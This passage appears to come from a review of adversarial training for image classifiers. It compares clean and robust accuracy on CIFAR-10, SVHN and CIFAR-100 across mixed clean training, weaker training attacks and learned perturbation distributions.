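Mixing clean examples into training doesn't always improve clean accuracy much. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, training on half clean and half attacked inputs puts the attack rate at ten times the 5% threshold, so the fully robust classifier is still optimal. They also report that clean accuracy on real images still drops when the training batches include clean ones. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on a weighted sum of clean and robust losses. Reducing the robust loss's weight from 2 to 0.5 raised clean accuracy only from 83.9% to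 85.1%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 41.8% to 39.6%.

The largest differences in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 come from training against weaker attacks. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, random noise of the permitted size hardly changes the average of 10,000 weak features, so a defender who averages over such noise keeps 99.9% clean accuracy but has almost no robust accuracy. Conditional value at risk and Abram show the same pattern on real images. Abram was ten points more accurate than one-step training on clean CIFAR-10 images but 32 points less accurate under PGD. A developer could probably get much of the same clean accuracy from min-max training with a smaller $\varepsilon$, since Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls as the training attack gets stronger.

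Measuring the effect of averaging itself would require comparing networks with equal robust accuracy that were trained on the same share of clean examples. The closest published comparison is by Dong and colleagues, who trained networks against a learned distribution of perturbations. These networks were at least as robust as networks trained with PGD within the same ball. Their clean accuracy was the same on CIFAR-10, 0.6 points higher on SVHN and 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-100. These gains are small compared with the gap of eight to ten points between ordinary and PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10, and the learned distribution was close to a worst case.
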